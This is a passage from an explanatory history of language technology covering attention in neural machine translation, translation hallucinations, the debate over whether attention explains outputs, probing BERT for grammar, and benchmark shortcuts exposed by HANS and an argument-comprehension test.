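| sees | 1, 0, 3 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| her | 0, 2, 1 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

If the vectors are (1, 0) for "Il", (0, 1) for "la" and (2, 2) for "voit", the decoder receives 0.11 × (1, 0) + 0.04 × (0, 1) + 0.84 × (2, 2), or about (1.80, 1.73), when it predicts "sees". The scoring network computes the weights, and training adjusts that network along with the rest of the model.

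The weights resemble Candide's alignments, except that one output word can draw on several source words. This helps with "her", because "la" usually means "the" and only the verb after it shows that it is a pronoun here. When the network trained by Bahdanau and colleagues translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both English words to produce "l'", because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

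Attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. The phrase-based system still scored higher, at 33.3, mainly because the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6.

### The 60 percent claim

Google's version was much larger, with eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. It handled rare words by splitting them into pieces, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud". Neural translators tended to skip parts of sentences, so the engineers added a penalty for translations that failed to cover the whole source sentence.

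Wu, Schuster and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that the network cut translation errors by about 60% compared with the phrase-based system. For each language pair, they sampled 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news websites. People fluent in both languages saw the two machine translations and a human one side by side and rated each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

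| Translation | Claimed improvement | Phrase-based | Neural | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 87% | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 |
| French to English | 83% | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 |
| English to French | 64% | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 |
| Spanish to English | 63% | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 |
| Chinese to English | 60% | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 |
| English to Chinese | 58% | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 |

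The percentages match the share of the gap that the network closed between the phrase-based system's scores and the human translators' scores, not a count of errors. For English to French, the gap was 5.496 − 4.932 = 0.564 and the network gained 0.363, or 64%. The same gain produces a higher percentage when the old system's score was already close to the human score. French to English gained only 0.30 points but closed 83% of its gap, while Chinese to English gained 0.57 points and closed 60%.

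The network did better in all six directions, so it was clearly an improvement. But the test sentences were simple and came without context, and the raters didn't always fully understand them. Even the human translations averaged only about 5 out of 6. The results therefore don't show that the network was nearly as good as a human at translating a contract or a novel.

Wu and colleagues also found that a higher BLEU score did not always bring a higher human rating. Extra training aimed directly at BLEU raised the English-to-French score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. They left that training out of the models used in the production tests.

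### Correcting and foreseeing errors

As with the 2003 network, an engineer can't edit a single entry to fix a mistake, such as translating "avocat" as "lawyer" instead of "avocado" in a recipe. Training the network on more recipes may help, but someone then has to check that its other translations haven't become worse.

The cause of an error is also harder to find. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) write that the reasons for a word choice are "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values". Even separating search failures from model failures, which had worked for Candide, became unreliable. When Koehn and Knowles made a neural system search more widely, it found translations to which the model assigned higher probabilities, but beyond a certain point these translations were worse, mostly because they were too short.

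Koehn and Knowles compared neural and phrase-based systems trained on the same text. With 385.7 million words of English and their Spanish translations, the neural system scored 31.1 BLEU, compared with 28.4 for the phrase-based system. With about a thousandth of that text, the neural system scored only 1.6, compared with 16.4 for the phrase-based system.

The neural system was unexpectedly better at rare words. In a German-to-English test, it correctly translated 60.1% of words that had never appeared in the training data, compared with 53.2% for the phrase-based system. But its mistakes were harder to spot. For "die Polizei ihn einkesselte" (the police closed in on him), the phrase-based system left the unknown verb in German, while the neural system translated it as "stabbed". The neural system also dropped more words, an estimated 3,769 out of 64,379, compared with 2,274 for the phrase-based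 system.

Unfamiliar subjects caused the worst failures. On legal text, systems trained only on medical text scored 3.9 if neural and 10.2 if phrase-based. The film-subtitle line "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") shows what such scores mean in practice:

| Training text | Neural translation | Phrase-based translation |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
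| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |

Readers can tell that something is wrong with "To Schaue by itself" because it still contains a German word. "And you see" has no such sign of error, so phrase-based systems could mislead readers too. But the neural outputs are fluent throughout and have almost nothing to do with the source.

### Hallucinations and how often they occur

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, called translations "completely untethered from the source material" hallucinations, and found them easily with a simple search. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguished two forms that appear in ordinary use. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, one network translated a German sentence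 about rigorous controls as a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination repeats itself. In one case, a sentence about 30 million pizzas became a string of phrases about the United States.

Raunak and colleagues traced some hallucinations to the training text. In one experiment they added 21,000 wrong sentence pairs to 160,000 German-English pairs and tested the resulting networks on 21 sentences. When the wrong pairs matched many different German sentences with the same few English ones, the network hallucinated on nine of the 21, and eight of its outputs copied a training sentence exactly. When the wrong pairs matched the same few German sentences with many different English ones, the network produced repetitive nonsense for 16. A network trained without the wrong pairs made neither kind of error. On an ordinary test set, all the networks had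 BLEU scores between 33.3 and 34.0, so an engineer relying on that score would not have noticed the problem.

In another experiment, they looked for training sentences that the network had memorised, meaning that it translated them well only if it had been trained on them. They then tried adding each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of each sentence. Of the 100 most memorised sentences, 51 produced a hallucination with at least one of the words, compared with one of 100 random sentences.

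Hallucinations are rare between major languages and common elsewhere. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested M2M-100, a family of networks that covers 100 languages, in 64 directions into and out of English. The table shows the average share of translations that were hallucinations, by how much training text the language had:

| Network size (parameters) | Little text | Moderate text | Plentiful text |
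|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| 12 billion | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0.000% |

A few very bad translation directions raise the averages. For the largest network, the median hallucination rate among languages with little text was 2.19%. Some hallucinations were also toxic, including more than one in eight of those in Tamil. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches for such outputs in the web text that the training data came from.

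They detected detached hallucinations by measuring how much the source sentence contributes to each output word. This method can show that a translation is unconnected to its source, but it can't explain why the network chose those words. It also requires access to the network's internal numbers, which OpenAI does not release for ChatGPT, so they left ChatGPT out of this comparison. In a separate test with misspellings and other small changes to the source, ChatGPT's failures in March 2023 were different. It often answered in the wrong language, added text or declined to translate, and a second attempt usually fixed the problem.

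Recent measurements of hallucination concentrate on languages with little text, so it is harder to establish how often the leading systems of 2025 and 2026 hallucinate when translating between major languages. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), annotators checked translations by five large language models between Bangla and Sylheti, a closely related language, using 200 sentences in each direction. They typically found hallucinated or inconsistent content in 15–17% of translations, and in 12.6–13.8% when the prompt included guidance on the dialect. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Guerreiro and colleagues, who used automatic detectors.

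*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that hallucinations were common in every model's output for Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. The problem was especially bad for medical conversations, where in many cases a model's translations of the entire set were hallucinations.

### Does attention explain the output?

Attention seemed to restore some of the transparency that the phrase table had offered. For any output word, an engineer can print the weights on the source words, which Bahdanau and colleagues presented as an intuitive way to inspect a translation. Koehn and Knowles compared these weights with the word alignments of a traditional statistical program. In five of six translation directions, the source word with the most attention was the aligned word 73–78% of the time. From German to English, it was only 15%. Nearly all the weights were one position off,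 yet the translations were good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation.

The wider dispute concerned other tasks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first ranked the words in each text by attention and by how much the output changed when they deleted or slightly altered each word, and found that the rankings agreed only weakly. For film reviews, the correlation between attention and the effect of slight alterations was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. The difference makes sense because a recurrent encoder mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so weight on the position of "waste" is also partly weight on the rest of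 the text.

Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the output. When they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, the weights they found often left the output almost the same. For one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the substitutes on "was", but the network gave the same probability that the review was negative. They concluded that one can't say the network classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste".

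Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of it. Replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, therefore doesn't show that any trained network would produce the new ones. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

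They proposed four tests. In the first, they forced the network to weight all words equally. This made almost no difference on two news-sorting tasks, so those tasks could not be used to judge attention. In the second, they trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varied from the starting point alone. In the third, they trained a single rival network to give the same outputs as the original on all texts while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the rival's attention could not differ from the original's as much as the weights Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text.

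The fourth test gave the attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights identify informative words, they should help it. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the word weights | Diabetes in hospital records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All words equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.905 |
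| Rival network's attention | 0.503 | 0.700 |

So the original weights contained much more information about which words matter than the rival weights did. On a fourth task, classifying anaemia, the rival weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that rival attention exists and that researchers should be wary of treating attention as the only true explanation of a decision.

The two sides were partly arguing about different standards, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the output. SHRDLU's chain of goals was faithful. A heat map that highlights "waste" is plausible to anyone who reads the review, regardless of how the network reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation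 may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one after a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

So asking people whether an explanation looks right can't test its faithfulness. One alternative is to delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. Another is to look for two models that behave identically but receive different explanations, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular task or type of input. Jain and Wallace's results already suggest that faithfulness varies in this way, since changing the attention did change the output when their network detected diabetes from a few telltale words.

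In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) altered the attention weights of a German-to-English translation network. The network still produced 68% of the same function words, such as "the" and "of", but only 21% of the same content words, such as nouns and verbs. Attention evidently matters a good deal for choosing content words, but the weights are a poor guide to why the network chose particular function words.

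### Readers' trust in fluent translations

Most people who use translation software can't read the source text, so they can judge whether the result is fluent but not whether it is correct. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Candide had earlier compared better with SYSTRAN on fluency than on adequacy, but neural systems made fluent errors more of a concern.

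In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how such errors affect trust. They showed 89 American adults five machine translations of news passages. After each, the participants rated their trust in the translation and the system, then saw a human translation and rated both again. The first three translations and the last were good, and were the same for everyone. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 28 saw a fluent but misleading one, and 32 saw a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning.

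In Martindale and Carpuat's study, the clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, but trust recovered with the next good translation. The misleading translation had no significant effect compared with the control group, though the researchers had expected it to do the most damage because people would feel deceived once they saw the correct version. Average trust in the misleading translation rose from 3.00 to 3.11 after people read the human version, a difference well within chance.

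This was a small pilot with one example of each error, and the participants risked nothing by trusting a bad translation. Martindale and Carpuat also didn't check whether people had understood the human version, so some of those who saw the misleading translation may not have realised it was wrong.

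## BERT: what it learned of grammar and what its scores hid

The network behind Google Translate in 2016 used attention but also had recurrent layers, which process a sentence one word at a time. In 2017 researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, a design that dropped the recurrent layers and relied on attention. A year later Google released BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in missing words. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues reported record results on eleven language tasks. Nobody had given BERT a grammar, so researchers wanted to know whether it had learned one from text. They also wanted to know whether its high scores showed that it could work out what a sentence means.

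### Inside a transformer layer

Like the 2003 network, a transformer first looks up a vector for each token. It then adds a second vector that depends on the token's position, because attention alone does not account for word order. A stack of layers then updates all the vectors. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small network, which processes each position separately.

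In Google's translation network, attention connected each word of the translation to the words of the source. In a transformer, it can also connect the words of a single text to one another. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, use the example "We were sitting on the river bank", where "river" shows that "bank" has nothing to do with money. The attention step updates the vector for "bank" as follows:

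1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights. This gives every token three new vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query of "bank" with the key of every token in the text. To get a token's score, it multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products and divides by √d, where d is how many numbers each vector holds.
3. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
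4. The output for "bank" is the weighted average of all the value vectors.

Suppose the query of "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 1), so that √d is 2. With invented keys for three of the tokens, the arithmetic is:

| Token | Key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 / 2 = 3 | 0.72 |
| bank | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 / 2 = 2 | 0.27 |
| were | (0, 2, −1, −1) | −2 / 2 = −1 | 0.01 |

Most of the output for "bank" therefore comes from the value vector of "river". Training sets the three tables of weights.

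A layer runs several of these attention steps, called heads, side by side, each with its own tables. The layer combines their results and adds them to the token's old vector. The small network then processes the sum, and the layer adds that result too. After a few layers, the vector at "bank" can depend on every word in the text.

A transformer can train on large amounts of text quickly because it doesn't have to finish processing one word before starting the next. It also produces far more attention weights than the translation network did. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers with 16 heads each, for a total of 384. For a 20-token sentence, each head computes 20 × 20 weights, so the model computes 153,600. An engineer can print all of them, but the dispute over whether attention explains an output applies to these weights too.

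### Learning to fill in blanks

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. For many tasks the later words are just as useful, but if attention runs in both directions, information about a token can reach its own position through its neighbours, which makes the token trivial to predict. Devlin and colleagues avoided this by hiding some of the tokens and training BERT to predict them.

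The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random and replaced most of them with a special marker for a blank. BERT then predicted the original tokens. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", BERT gave a probability to each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and training raised the probability of "are". The marker never occurs in ordinary use, so the program replaced 10% of the picked tokens with random tokens and left another 10% unchanged. In a second exercise, BERT predicted whether one passage followed another in the original text. The training text contained 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from the English Wikipedia.

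To use BERT for a particular task, a developer adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples, which adjusts all of BERT's weights. This step is called fine-tuning. Starting from the weights Google had published, anyone with one of the company's specialised processors could reproduce any result in the paper within an hour.

Devlin and colleagues compared BERT with other systems on GLUE, a collection of tests that includes judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's official score was 80.5, and the previous record, by OpenAI's first GPT model, was 72.8. The table shows some of the individual results, with an average that leaves out one problematic test:

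| Test | OpenAI's GPT | BERT, 110 million parameters | BERT, 340 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (392,000 training examples) | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| The same question (2,500 training examples) | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Is the film review positive? | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Average of eight tests | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

The smaller BERT is the same size as GPT and has nearly the same design, except that GPT's attention covers only earlier tokens. Using context from both sides probably accounts for much of BERT's lead, although BERT also trained on more text.

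### Does prediction teach grammar?

Two years before BERT, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether recurrent networks could make verbs agree with their subjects. They collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and gave the networks the words before the verb. A network passed if it preferred the correct verb form, such as "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The hard sentences contain attractors, nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, such as "cabinet".

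A network trained specifically to choose between singular and plural was wrong only 0.83% of the time. This was weak evidence that it had mastered the rule, because a similar network that received only the nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time. In most sentences the subject is close to the verb, so a crude method gives the right answer. The gap was much wider on sentences with four attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number. There the first network was wrong 17.6% of the time, and networks that received only nouns were wrong as much as 84% of the time.

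Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. Linzen and colleagues trained one that was wrong in 6.78% of all sentences and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. Google's far larger network, with about a billion parameters, chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone does not teach a network this kind of grammar.

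That conclusion lasted less than two years. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, including Linzen, tested better-tuned recurrent networks that had also learned only by prediction. On the 2016 sentences, their English network performed almost as well as the one Linzen and colleagues had trained specifically for the task.

They also made the test stricter. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without using the grammar. Gulordava and colleagues therefore replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical type, which produced nonsense in the manner of Chomsky's green ideas. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". These are the percentages of correct choices,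 where a coin toss would give 50:

| Language | Five-word n-gram model, nonsense | Recurrent network, original sentences | Recurrent network, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 52.8 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| English | 43.4 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 61.7 | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| Russian | 56.8 | 96.1 | 88.8 |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense versions, only slightly better than the network. The English figures are the least certain because they come from only 41 original sentences and their nonsense versions. Across dozens of networks in each language, those with lower perplexity also tended to get more verbs right. Learning grammar therefore appears to help lower perplexity, although perplexity can't be used to tell which regularities a network has learned.

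BERT did better still. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, expected a network without recurrent layers to fail such tests and was surprised when BERT passed. On the Wikipedia sentences, BERT chose the right verb 96–97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four. On the English nonsense sentences, the smaller version scored 83% and the larger one 80%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because BERT also receives the words after the verb. *Does BERT agree?* (Bacon and Regier, 2019) extended the testing to 26 languages, and BERT chose the right form in 94.3% of cases.

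*Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) reported less favourable results. It tested BERT on 10,000 generated nonsense sentences for each of several constructions, whereas Goldberg had only 72 nonsense pairs with attractors. BERT did well when no attractor came between subject and verb, but its accuracy fell close to chance in sentences such as "The gift in the origins reflects", where "origins" is the attractor. When Lasri and colleagues changed one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences, the words nearest the verb often mattered most, even if they were in a separate clause and had no bearing on agreement.

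BERT had evidently learned something that works like the agreement rule in ordinary text, but it was partly tied to familiar combinations of words. This need not mean that BERT failed to learn grammar. Lasri and colleagues point out that some linguists think human grammar also depends on particular words, and people may make similar errors. But the Italian speakers lost only about six points on nonsense sentences and still scored far above chance.

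### Looking for parse trees inside BERT

Agreement tests use only a network's output. To examine its activations, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as a word's part of speech, while keeping the network's own weights fixed.

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), Hewitt and Manning looked for whole parse trees. They measured the distance between two words by counting the links between them in a dependency tree. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links from it. Given all these distances, one can redraw the tree by joining the words that are one link apart.

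The probe tests whether these distances are present in the activations. If hᵢ is the vector for word i in one of BERT's layers, the probe computes:

squared distance between words i and j = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

B is a table of weights that turns each vector into a new one, usually with fewer numbers, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. Hewitt and Manning trained B on hand-parsed sentences to make the squared distances match the number of links, d(i, j). For each sentence of n words, training reduces:

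(1/n²) × sum over all pairs of words of | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

A small invented example shows why B is necessary. Let the vectors be (1, 0, 5) for "chef", (0, 0, 1) for "was" and (1, 1.73, 1) for "store", and let B drop the third number:

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef – was | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| chef – store | 3 | 19 | 3 |
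| store – was | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the full vectors, "was" is closer to "store" than to "chef". The third number might hold something unrelated to grammar, such as the topic. Without it, the distances match the tree. A second table of weights, trained in the same way, recovers each word's depth in the tree, which shows the direction of the links.

Hewitt and Manning found such tables for BERT and for ELMo, the earlier network whose vectors had improved Kitaev and Klein's parser. They found none for simpler comparison vectors, such as ones that ignore a word's context. The trees contained errors. The probe sometimes attached "the" to a verb, which Hewitt admits in the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* no parser would do. But in a handful of example sentences, the probe kept the subject and its verb close together as Hewitt added more plural nouns between them.

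### Two objections to probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may have learned the grammar itself instead of finding it in the network. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. A word keeps its label wherever it occurs, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising them. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real property and on the random labels its selectivity. These are the results for parts of speech in ELMo:

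| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (no hidden layer) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

All three probes score about the same on the real labels, but the largest could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). The structural probe is less open to this objection because it has no hidden layer and it failed on vectors that ignore context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, repeats the warning that when selectivity is low, one can't tell what a probe has used.

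Even a well-designed probe can detect a property that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the output. Yonatan Belinkov made this point in an influential 2022 review of probing. In 2025, Ananth Agarwal and three colleagues, including Manning, reported that the results of syntax probes don't explain how well models do on tests of grammar.

### The state of the evidence in 2026

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on what transformers learn about syntax. For English, the most comparable results come from BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The average score was 72%, against 50% for guessing, and the best model matched or beat people in seven of eleven categories.

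Scores depended heavily on the type of grammar. Median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for most categories in which grammar and meaning interact, including rules about which noun a pronoun can refer to and where words such as "any" and "ever" can appear. One exception to these lower scores was ellipsis, or leaving out words that the reader can supply, but BLiMP covers only a few simple forms of it.

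Probes of the networks' internal states don't show this difference. Graichen and colleagues counted 147 studies that used probes, and 85% found the syntax they were looking for, with similar success for properties that models handle well and those they handle badly. Publication bias may explain some of this, since failed searches are harder to publish. But the results also fit the objection that a probe can find information the model doesn't use.

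To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Only 19% of the studies in the review did so. The review's evidence is also narrow, because 69% of the articles covered only English and 58% of the results concerned BERT or one of its variants.

Solinsky and Pakhomov published an experiment of this kind in November 2026, testing how Pythia-70M, a small open model, handles singular and plural. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a short list of recurring features, and found features that appear on plural subjects, such as "men" in "the men in the park". When they removed these features from "men", the model produced singular verbs such as "is" instead of "are". The reverse change made it produce plural verbs instead of singular ones.

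Features for the singular had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, which neither the model's output nor an ordinary probe would have shown. They found similar results in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. In Pythia-70M, they also found that only some of the features active on plural nouns affect the verb. A probe could have detected the plural from any of these features, including those that make no difference to agreement.

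This is a better answer to the question about "The keys to the cabinet" than researchers had in 2018, because they can now point to something in the activations that changes the verb. But it covers only one rule of English in three models, and Pythia-70M is smaller than either version of BERT.

### HANS and the shortcut of shared words

While some researchers looked for grammar in BERT, others asked whether BERT used it. In MultiNLI, one of the tests in GLUE, a model must judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that networks could do well on this test with a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" followed by "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for "The doctors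 visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctors".

They built a test called HANS with 30,000 pairs of sentences, half of which the shortcut gets wrong. The smaller version of BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI after fine-tuning, had these results:

| Shortcut | Example where it fails | Accuracy where it works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sentence contains all the words of the second | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
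| The second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| The second sentence is a complete branch of the first one's parse tree | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would have given 50%, so scores this low suggest consistent use of a wrong method. BERT got every pair wrong when the only change was swapping the subject and the object. Adding a parse tree did not solve the problem, as SPINN, a network that receives each sentence's tree as input, scored at most 11% in the last column.

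People found HANS harder than MultiNLI too. Crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves of the test, so they were not relying on the shortcut.

The training examples were largely to blame, because they gave BERT little reason to use grammar instead of the shortcut of shared words. Of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a "not" in only the first sentence, so a network could handle them by learning a separate rule about "not". McCoy and colleagues argue that BERT probably had the grammar it needed, since it could choose the right verb, which requires telling subjects from other nouns.

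They tested this by adding 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to BERT's training data, and its accuracy rose to nearly 100% in every category. Some of this was real learning, since BERT still got every subject-object swap right when they left swaps out of the added examples. But with passives, it had apparently replaced one shortcut with another. When the only passives added were ones where the second sentence does not follow from the first, BERT answered "no" to every passive, including the pair "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the second sentence does follow.

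### A near-human score from the word "not"

A second case involved a 2018 test about arguments. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the test-taker must choose which of two statements connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right answer is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

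BERT's best run on a test of argument comprehension scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) doubted that this score reflected comprehension, because the items require knowledge about the world that the test doesn't supply. They counted the words in each item's two possible answers and found that "not" was a clue to the right one. In 64% of the items, only one answer contained "not", and that answer was right in 61% of those cases. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", were weaker clues.

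They then trained BERT on the two statements alone, without the claim or the reason. No one can judge an argument that way, yet BERT's best run scored 71%. Adding back only the reason raised this to 75%, and adding back only the claim raised it to 73%, so cues of this kind could account for the full 77%.

As a final check, Niven and Kao added a copy of each test item with the opposite claim, such as "Google is a harmful monopoly". In each copy, the wrong statement became the right one and vice versa, so "not" appeared equally often in right and wrong statements and no longer helped BERT choose. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its median was about 50%, the same as guessing.

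Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. Their evidence is strong for this test, but BERT had only 1,210 training examples, so the experiment doesn't show what it could have learned from more or better ones.

### Two explanations for one score

A network that scores 84% on an inference test may be working out who did what to whom, or it may be using cues that happen to match the right answers. Both explanations predict the same score. People could find out how SHRDLU reached an answer by reading its procedures. BERT's weights have been public since 2018, but nobody can read them that way, so researchers have to devise sentences for which the two explanations predict different answers.

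Such tests can reveal only shortcuts that someone has thought of. McCoy and colleagues started from what linguists know about sentence structure, and Niven and Kao counted words in the test items. Neither group found its shortcut by inspecting the network. If BERT also relied on a subtler pattern that nobody suspected, both tests could have missed it.

BERT's score of zero on swapped subjects and objects could mean that it had never learned to tell subjects from objects, or that fine-tuning had taught it to ignore the difference. Only the agreement tests and the extra training made the second explanation more likely.

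Later models have done better on trick examples like these. In Glavaš and Vulić's experiments, RoBERTa scored well above BERT on them despite its similar design, so some of BERT's weakness came from its training rather than the transformer itself. The failures of 2019 therefore don't predict how the models of 2026 would score.

It is less clear whether the newer models still use shortcuts. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles, only one of which used HANS. Their open questions include when transformers fall back on superficial patterns and whether larger models do better because they generalise or because they have memorised more examples. HANS can no longer settle this for a new model, because McCoy and colleagues published the test online in 2019. A model that now gets every pair right may have learned to tell subjects from objects, or its training text may have included the answers.

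## From GPT-2 to the models of 2026, prediction at scale

BERT needed extra training on labelled examples for each new task. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI showed with GPT-2 and GPT-3 that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can do many tasks without that step if a user writes the task as the beginning of a text. Prediction became a general way to build language systems, and the systems became far larger.

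### What good prediction can require

Different sentences call for different kinds of knowledge:

| Beginning of the text | Likely next token | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| The letters that my aunt sent last week | were | Grammar: the verb agrees with "letters", not "aunt" or "week" |
| Oslo is the capital of | Norway | A fact |
| Seventeen plus twenty-six is forty- | three | Arithmetic |
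| Anna left her phone in the drawer and her keys in her coat. To make a call, she opened the | drawer | Inference: she needs the phone, and the phone is in the drawer |

In the last example, a trigram model uses only "opened the" and would probably predict "door". A network that uses the whole passage can do better, and training rewards it in the same way for all four predictions. But training doesn't specify the method. A network could produce "three" by adding or by recalling a memorised sum, and the error on that token would be the same.

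In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, contrasts modern AI with the way people usually build software. He writes that most modern AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, which he calls a "much simpler and less interpretable process".

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had recommended. To get a summary of an article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after it, because people on the web often write this before a summary. To get a translation, they gave the model example sentences paired with their translations, with an equals sign between the two, followed by a new sentence and another equals sign.

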